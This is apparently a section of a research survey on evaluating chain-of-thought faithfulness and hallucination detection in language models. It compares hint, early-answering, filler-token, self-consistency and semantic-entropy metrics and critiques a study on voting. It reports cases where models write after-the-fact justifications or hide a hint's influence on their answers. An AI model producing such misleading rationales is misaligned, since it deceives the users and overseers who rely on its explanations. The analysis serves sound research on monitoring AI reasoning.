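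Which model is better also depends on the test. The chat version of LLaMA 2 7B passes the hint test far more often than the base version, but it does worse on the tests of early answering, filler tokens and added mistakes. A developer could conclude from this table that chat training made the model either more or less faithful.

GPT-2's scores show that a test can measure something other than faithfulness. GPT-2 is an old, weak model that rarely changes its answer when the chain of thought or prompt changes. It therefore passes every example on the two tests that count a changed answer as a failure, and fails every example on the three that require a change.

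CC-SHAP correlated positively with the inserted-word test more often than with any other test. Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the tests three times on one task with seven models. Results from the existing tests varied considerably between runs because the models wrote different explanations each time, while CC-SHAP scores barely changed. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that CC-SHAP measures whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

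### Different attributes or poor instruments

Some disagreement between the tests is expected because they measure different things. The hint test checks whether a chain mentions a known influence, while early answering checks whether the answer depends on the chain. A model could rely on every step it wrote and never mention the hint that prompted its reasoning. If this difference explained all the disagreement, "process faithfulness" would cover several attributes, each needing its own score.

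Tests of nearly the same thing can disagree. The early answering test removes part of the chain of thought, and the filler token test replaces all of it. On ComVE, a commonsense benchmark, early answering changed the answer of LLaMA 2 7B chat in 69% of examples, but filler tokens changed it in only 38%. It is hard to see why a model would depend more on part of its chain than on the whole. Truncation can leave an unfinished sentence, which may confuse the model whatever its reasoning was.

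Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared two newer metrics on four models and six datasets. The first averages three checks:

- whether the explanation can answer questions generated from it;
- whether the model changes its answer when the explanation is rewritten to support a different one;
- whether the model notices that information is missing when key words disappear from the question.

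The second metric is nearly the same as the middle check used alone. The model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer, and the original explanation passes if a new session, given the rewritten version, produces that different answer.

Although the two metrics overlap, they disagreed on 50.4% of explanations. Dhaini and colleagues take this as a sign that the metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness. However, they had to convert the first metric's score into a pass or fail, and the cut-off they used may account for some of the disagreement. On school mathematics, the metrics disagreed on an average of 129 explanations per model, and in 119 of those cases only the first metric passed the explanation. A stricter cut-off could remove many of these disagreements without changing how either metric ranks explanations.

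However, cut-offs can't explain all the disagreements between the two metrics. On a sarcasm task, 83 of Mistral 7B's 88 disagreements were explanations that passed only the first metric, while 83 of Llama 8B's 99 passed only the second. Any single cut-off that reduced disagreements for one model would increase them for the other.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that no gold-standard metric of faithfulness exists, so comparing the available metrics shows how far they agree but not whether any of them is valid.

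### Testing the tests on known cases

Testing a faithfulness metric requires explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create them by editing the facts stored in a model. For example, they edit one copy of a model to represent Rihanna as a researcher and another to represent her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

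They then count how often each test gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Guessing would succeed half the time. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on simple facts like this one and on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
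| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

The filler tokens test identified the right explanation 82% of the time with Qwen and 28% with Gemma. Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, but it was significantly better than chance in only five of eight comparisons. No test was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions. These results make it hard to explain the disagreement between tests only by the different attributes they measure.

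The inserted-word test scored 0.000 throughout, but this is misleading because the test returns only pass or fail. It often gives both explanations the same result, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. Scoring the filler-token test as pass or fail lowered its result for Qwen on simple facts from 0.824 to 0.008. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that tests should produce continuous scores, which is sensible, although counting ties as errors exaggerates the advantage of such scores.

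The known cases have weaknesses too. In the main experiments, the researchers edited beliefs by stating new facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. They checked the edits by testing whether each model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. The models nearly always did so for simple facts, but less than half the time for a set of analogies about capital cities, so poor results on the analogies may be due to the edits.

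*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two models, one of which was expected to be more faithful than the other. All of its metrics differed significantly between the two models, but one ranked them in the wrong order. A significant difference between models is therefore not enough to validate a metric.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) instead compares metrics with human labels, and reports that the metrics fail to detect unfaithful chains when the model's answer is wrong. It also reports that the benchmark's documentation swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers, so anyone who relied on the documentation would have concluded that the metrics fail when the answer is correct. Human labels are themselves a questionable standard if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation.

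### Unfaithfulness on ordinary questions

Hints and corrupted chains are artificial, and a model might behave differently without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead uses pairs of ordinary questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where answering no to both is a contradiction.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was further south, it correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was further south, it often answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200.

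The evaluator sees two incompatible answers, each with a reasonable-looking argument. Arcuschin and colleagues infer that the model is biased towards "no" on questions of this type and produces arguments to fit. To rule out random errors, they asked each question ten times and counted a pair only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points. They also required the model to show a bias towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question, and the errors to go in the same direction as the bias.

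GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of 4,834 pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on 0.04%. These rates are not comparable with the 80% or more from the hint test, which counts only answers that the hint changed. Removing ambiguous questions lowered the rates considerably, from a range of 3.2% to 19.6% in earlier versions of the study.

A different wording might also lead a model to recall different facts, and each chain could then be faithful to what the model recalled at the time. This could explain many of the cases, since 52% of the unfaithful pairs in the typical model involved changed facts, such as two release dates for one film, with no change in the type of argument. In another 18%, the argument changed but the facts didn't, which recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the bias in the model's internal activity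 before it began to reason.

The two patterns bear on whether process faithfulness needs its own score. When a model changes a film's release date to suit its answer, at least one of the dates is false, so checking for hallucination against real-world facts could catch the change. That check would miss a change in the argument alone, since every fact may still be true. Hallucination and unfaithfulness also overlapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a short thinking budget, it declined to answer some questions for lack of information, but with a much longer one it invented reasons to say yes or no, and its unfaithfulness rate rose slightly.

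Arcuschin and colleagues also found illogical shortcuts in difficult mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for $n=2$, then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every $n \geq 2$. The model labelled the step invalid when asked about it separately, but it may not have detected the error while writing, so the chain could be an accurate record of bad reasoning, like rationale C. However, the claim of a careful examination is at least unsupported, because the chain doesn't contain one.

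### Omitting a cause without misreporting the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to consider option B, and the model then generates a good argument for B and chooses B because of it. A chain of thought that gives only the argument includes something that affected the answer. It omits the hint, but a few sentences can't describe everything in a model's computation.

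They support this with a method called *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $x$ and chain $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the hint and the chain that the model wrote after seeing it. Averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h,c) - p(x,c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x,c_h) - p(x,c).$$

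For example, the hinted answer might have a probability of 0.10 with the original prompt and chain. If adding the hint alone raises it to 0.40, the direct effect is 0.30. If swapping in the new chain alone raises it to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the chains never mentioned the hint. This means the chains influenced the answers and were not just written to justify them afterward.

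This is good evidence that the chain influenced the answer, but it doesn't fully rebut the charge of unfaithfulness, because someone who reads the chain still doesn't learn that a different hint would have produced a different answer. A chain that carries the hint's influence without revealing it may even be harder to distrust, because its argument does support the answer. The same objection applies to the finding that many chains that fail the hint test pass others, such as the filler-token test, because those tests check whether the text affects the answer, not whether it is complete.

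Their other main argument is that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. They sampled 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses mentions it:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $n$ is the number of responses that follow the hint and $c$ is the number of those that mention it. With the professor's hint, gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at $k=16$, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. More attempts made little difference to the small models with the metadata and black-square hints.

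Zaman and Srivastava consider whether faithful@$k$ merely picks out the occasional faithful response, and they cite its steady rise with $k$ as evidence against this. But the formula rises with $k$ whenever any response mentions the hint. If 13 of 128 responses mentioned it at random, faithful@16 would be 0.84. The flat results for the other hints don't settle the question either, because they would also occur if models almost never mentioned those hints. Users also normally see only one of the 16 responses that faithful@16 considers.

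The objection still identifies a real ambiguity, because giving a false reason and omitting a reason are different faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) distinguishes them. In one of its examples, a model says it chose a television show because the show is famous, which was not the real cause. In other cases, the chain states no false cause but omits so much that a reader can't predict what the model will do. An evaluator could give one score for whether the stated reasons affected the answer and another for whether they are enough to predict the model's behaviour when the input changes. A chain that omits the professor's hint could then pass on the first score and fail on the second.

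## Agreement across repeated samples as a sign of hallucination or faithfulness

To measure how often a model's responses to a repeated question agree, an evaluator needs no source, reference solution or access to the model's internal activity. Wang, Wei and colleagues used this agreement to choose an answer. Other researchers soon began to treat disagreement as a warning of hallucination, usually meaning content that is false about the world. A "hallucination" score computed this way is also a cross-sample agreement score, which makes it harder to keep the scores separate.

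### Checking each sentence against other samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model that knows a fact will tend to repeat it, whereas details it invents will differ from one sample to the next. Their method takes one main response and draws 20 more to the same prompt. A language model then reads each sample and decides whether it supports a given sentence of the main response. If $x_i^n$ is 0 when sample $n$ supports sentence $i$ and 1 when it doesn't, the sentence's hallucination score is

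$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n.$$

A version that needs less compute averages the probability of contradiction from an NLI model. In rationale B from the pen example, the sentence about the shop on Elm Street scores 0.95 if only one of the 20 samples also mentions the shop.

The prompt gives the language model the same question an evaluator would use to check faithfulness to a source, but replaces the source with another response. The method therefore measures whether responses support one another, and their truth is inferred from that support.

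### Ten answers grouped by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, score the question instead of the sentence. They sample ten answers and put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In the simplest version, if a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, then

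$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Suppose a model answers the question about Dana's pens ten times:

| Meaning | Wordings | Answers | $p_c$ | $-p_c \ln p_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 pens | "7", "Seven are left", "Dana has 7 pens" | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 8 pens | "8", "She has eight" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 17 pens | "17 pens" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all differed. Grouping by meaning matters because ten differently worded versions of "7" would also score 2.30 if the evaluator compared only the words.

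The entropy depends on the sizes of the groups, not on which group is right. If six answers had been 8 and three had been 7, it would still be 0.90. All ten responses also share this score, although six are correct and four are wrong. SelfCheckGPT, by contrast, gives a main response of 7 a score of 0.4 and a main response of 8 a score of 0.7 when it checks them against these ten samples, but only because 7 is more common among the samples.

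Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect *confabulations*, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model may answer differently if asked again. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They excluded errors that a model makes consistently and stated that the method does not guarantee factuality.

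### Early and current results

In the original study, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled 1,908 sentences for accuracy. The best version of their method scored 93.4 at finding inaccurate sentences, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Guessing would have scored 73.0, because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. On the harder task of finding the worst errors in passages that were not wholly invented, it scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for guessing.

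Later work mostly reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Somers' D, used above for ROSCOE, is twice the AUROC minus 1. In a 2024 test by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of tasks and models (LLaMA 2, Falcon and an early Mistral), while the three methods they compared it with scored about 0.69 or 0.70.

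The newest broad comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, drawing five samples per question. The table gives AUROC for two of its four main models. Perplexity needs only one response and measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words in it.

| Task | Model | SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
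|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.737 | 0.625 | 0.760 |
| Question answering | Qwen3 14B | 0.629 | 0.587 | 0.672 |
| Summarisation | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.644 | 0.521 | 0.644 |
| Summarisation | Qwen3 14B | 0.589 | 0.520 | 0.541 |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.810 | 0.509 | 0.783 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3 14B | 0.611 | 0.616 | 0.776 |

Perplexity beat both sampling methods on question answering for all four models, using a fraction of the computation. All four are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

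Semantic entropy did better in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.83 on three question-answering datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B it averaged 0.760, compared with 0.625 in the table. That study drew ten samples instead of five and used different datasets. It also counted refusals to answer as hallucinations, whereas Li, Fang and colleagues left them out. Refusals contain no invented content, so counting them changes what the detector has to detect. *The Illusion of Progress* also found that simple statistics about answer length could match or beat semantic entropy, so a good AUROC may not show that a detector is sensitive to what a model knows.

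On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.595 and approximations of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.579. A detector that combined 31 features, including semantic entropy, scored 0.825. Agreement therefore gives some information about hallucination, but how much depends heavily on the task, the model and how the evaluator labels the answers.

### Errors that recur in every sample

If all ten answers about Dana's pens had been 8, the semantic entropy would have been 0, the best possible score, even though 8 is wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* measures how well detectors handle such repeated errors. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that the model repeated in all 15 samples, which is no better than guessing and often worse.

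That result follows almost entirely from the definition. If every repeated error has an entropy of 0, no correct answer can score lower. The detector ties with correct answers that also have an entropy of 0, and ranks every other correct answer as riskier than the error. Its AUROC is then half the share of correct answers with an entropy of 0, so it cannot exceed 0.5. (The few values above 0.5 presumably arise because the detector draws its own samples, which may vary a little.)

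The frequency of these errors is a real finding, however. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Repeated errors therefore make up a growing share of what is left. If that share is $s$, the detector's overall AUROC is

$$A = s\,A_{\text{repeated}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{varying}}.$$

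For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the two values were 0.46 and 0.88, so $A$ would be 0.80 if 20% of errors were repeated and 0.63 if 60% were. The same detector can therefore get worse as models improve.

A second model can help detect errors that a model repeats across samples. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. *Too Consistent to Detect* uses this difference by training a small classifier on a second model's internal activity as it processes the first model's answer. Adding this classifier to one trained on the first model's own activity raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors in science from 0.79 to 0.87.

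Long responses raise a related problem, because a model builds on what it has already written. Once a rationale has mentioned a shop on Elm Street, its next sentence may describe the shop, and repeated samples of that sentence may well agree even if the shop is made up. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run of false claims with the ones that followed it. In four small Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, and there were almost four times as many of them as first claims. The comparison covers only false claims. If entropy also falls for true claims later in a response, the detector might still separate true from false about as well as before.

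### Agreement among reasoning traces

Samples can give the same answer for incompatible reasons. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a small reasoning model that was asked to name the city where a company founded by Robert Smith is headquartered. Three of its four responses answer New York, but one of the three identifies the company as Smith Barney, another considers Procter & Gamble and then "Smith & Nance", and the third settles on Ogilvy. Semantic entropy is based only on the answers, so it misses these differences in reasoning.

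Their detector, RACE, first condenses each chain of thought to the steps that lead to the answer. It then adds up four scores, all of which rise with the risk of hallucination:

- how strongly the steps of the main response contradict the chains in the other samples;
- how much the answers vary, using a refinement of semantic entropy called SINdex;
- how hard it is to predict the sampled answers from the main response's reasoning;
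- how many of the names and other entities in the original reasoning disappear when it is condensed.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, RACE had an AUROC of 0.767 to 0.810 across seven reasoning models. SINdex alone had 0.742 to 0.782, so adding the reasoning gave a modest gain. In separate tests of RACE's parts on five of the models, contradiction between chains was a slightly better predictor than variation in answers for all five. This result depended on condensing the chains first. Comparing the full chains gave only 0.58 to 0.66, probably because they include ideas that are later dropped, so two samples can contradict each other in passages that affected neither answer.

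Wang, Su and colleagues call the last of the four scores "internal coherence", but it doesn't measure contradictions, so it is not internal consistency in the sense used here. Used alone, it did little better than guessing, at 0.51 to 0.57.

RACE examines the reasoning, but in its test a judge model labelled a response as hallucinated only if the final answer did not match the reference. A chain that invented a company but still reached the right city would count as free of hallucination. The results show that disagreement between chains helps to predict wrong answers, but not how well it detects invented steps.

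### Predicting hallucination is different from measuring it

Agreement across samples can predict hallucination, but it doesn't measure it. Suppose an evaluator keeps the main response fixed and draws the other samples at a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The samples will agree more, so the main response's "hallucination" score will improve even though its text hasn't changed. Near a temperature of zero, almost every response would look free of hallucination.

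Samples can also disagree when all of them are correct. A model asked to name a Portuguese composer could give ten different correct answers. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and to "1 October 1998" in others. Their method put the two dates in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

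Measuring hallucination means comparing the content with a source or with facts. Manakul and colleagues also did this by replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article and keeping the same prompt. The correlation with people's ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86, and the score on the harder task of finding the worst errors rose from 53.2 to 65.3. On average, agreement between samples performed fairly close to comparison with the article, which makes it useful when no source exists, but it fell furthest behind on passages that mixed true and false statements.

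An evaluator might test whether hallucination and self-consistency are separate by scoring hallucination with SelfCheckGPT and self-consistency by the share of samples that agree. The two scores would correlate strongly because both count agreement among samples. The correlation would not show whether rationales that contradict themselves also contain more invented content.

### Does voting make reasoning more faithful?

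Agreement might also be related to process faithfulness. Rationales that misreport the model's reasoning may lead to scattered answers, in which case a majority vote would remove them. Or a model may strongly favour one answer before writing any rationale, repeat it in most samples and justify it differently each time. Voting would then favour the unfaithful rationales.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested this with four models on 100 problems from GSM8K. For each problem, a model wrote 1, 5 or 20 responses, and Mehta took the most common answer as the final one. Mehta scored faithfulness with a version of the early-answering test that asks the model for only the number. A response counts as faithful if its answer differs from this *direct answer*.

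| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model. In Mehta's view, GPT-5.2 gains accuracy while its faithfulness stays about the same, and Claude becomes much more faithful but less accurate because it "overthinks" easy problems.

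### What the faithfulness score tracks

Let $a$ be a model's accuracy with reasoning, $d$ the accuracy of its direct answers, and $f$ the faithfulness score. Whenever both answers are right, they are the same, so the response counts as unfaithful. This ties the three numbers together:

$$a - f \;\le\; d \;\le\; (1-f) + (1-a).$$

With one sample, DeepSeek had $a = 0.98$ and $f = 0.44$, so its direct answers must have been right 54% to 58% of the time. For a model this accurate, $f$ is close to $1-d$, the share of problems it gets wrong without reasoning. The score therefore mainly measures how much the model needs to write out its steps. Early answering has the same weakness, which is why it gives unduly low scores on easy questions.

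A mistake can also make a response count as faithful. If a model's direct answer about Dana's pens is 7, rationale A counts as unfaithful. Rationale C, which calculates 7 but concludes that 8 pens are left, counts as faithful because its contradictory ending changed the answer. An example in Mehta shows how this could affect a vote. Someone earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so the right answer is $10, but the five responses give $10, $12, $12, $12 and $10. If the direct answer was $10, the three wrong responses count as faithful and the two right ones don't.

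For any one problem, this score is the share of responses that disagree with the direct answer. Like the measures used to detect hallucination, it measures agreement between outputs, but here disagreement improves the model's score.

### The jump for Claude

The rise from 0.270 to 0.891 is hard to believe, even if the score is read as a measure of how much reasoning changes the answer. Mehta describes running the test on every response, and each response comes from a separate request with the same prompt and settings. No request contains any information about the others, so asking for five responses cannot make Claude overthink any of them. The average score per response should be about the same for 1, 5 and 20 samples.

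The increase of 0.62 is too large to be explained by chance. With 100 problems and one response each, a score of 0.27 has a margin of error of about 0.09 in either direction. The paper gives 0.04, which is too narrow for 100 yes-or-no results.

The score could change with the number of samples if the test was applied only to the answer that won the vote, but the paper's figures rule out a jump this large unless the direct answers also changed. With one sample, Claude's two answers matched on 73 problems. It got 22 problems wrong, so at least 51 of the matches were on a correct answer. With five samples, the vote was wrong on about 26 problems, so at least 25 of those 51 were still right and still matched the direct answer. The score could therefore be at most about 0.75.

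So the direct answers probably changed between runs, or the program failed to read them. They should hardly have changed, because Mehta requested them at a temperature of zero. Reading errors seem more plausible. The program allowed only 50 tokens for a direct answer and, if it found no clear statement of the result, took the last number in the text. If Claude began to work through the problem, the text would be cut off and the program would record an intermediate number. A failed request that returned nothing might also count as a different answer. In both cases, a data error would count as "faithfulness".

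Misreadings would have to be common to explain these results. If the true score stayed at 0.27 and every failure counted as faithful, 85% of the direct answers would have to fail in the five-sample run and 54% in the 20-sample run. The same short prompt apparently worked with one sample, so the token limit alone doesn't explain why it would fail so much more often later. A fault specific to those runs, such as rejected requests or a mismatch between problems and stored answers, seems more likely, but only the raw responses could confirm it.

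Other numbers also suggest that the data are faulty. An accuracy of 74.3% is impossible with 100 problems, and the paper's breakdown for 20 samples gives 74% (78 correct at the start, 18 lost and 14 gained). The total of 26 requests per problem is the sum of the 1, 5 and 20 responses, which leaves none for the direct answers. The starting accuracy of 78% is suspiciously low for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, given that the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by Nie and colleagues reached 85.8% on school mathematics. The program may have misread some correct responses, which would lower the accuracy score and raise the faithfulness score. Changing how answers were extracted also greatly changed RQEval's correlation between agreement and correctness.

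The fall in Claude's accuracy could also easily be due to chance ($p = 0.58$), so the study gives no good evidence that voting made Claude less accurate or more faithful. The smaller changes for the other models don't establish an effect of voting either. DeepSeek's accuracy stayed at 98%, so the rise in its faithfulness score from 0.440 to 0.541 would mainly mean that its direct answers were right less often in the later run. The number of samples should not affect those answers.

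A better experiment would draw one set of 20 responses, score each for process faithfulness, and compare the responses that gave the majority answer with those that did not. The hint test would suit this because a hint can both raise agreement and lower faithfulness. If a prompt suggests that Dana has 8 pens left, and 15 of the 20 responses adopt that answer without mentioning the hint, every rationale in the majority is unfaithful.
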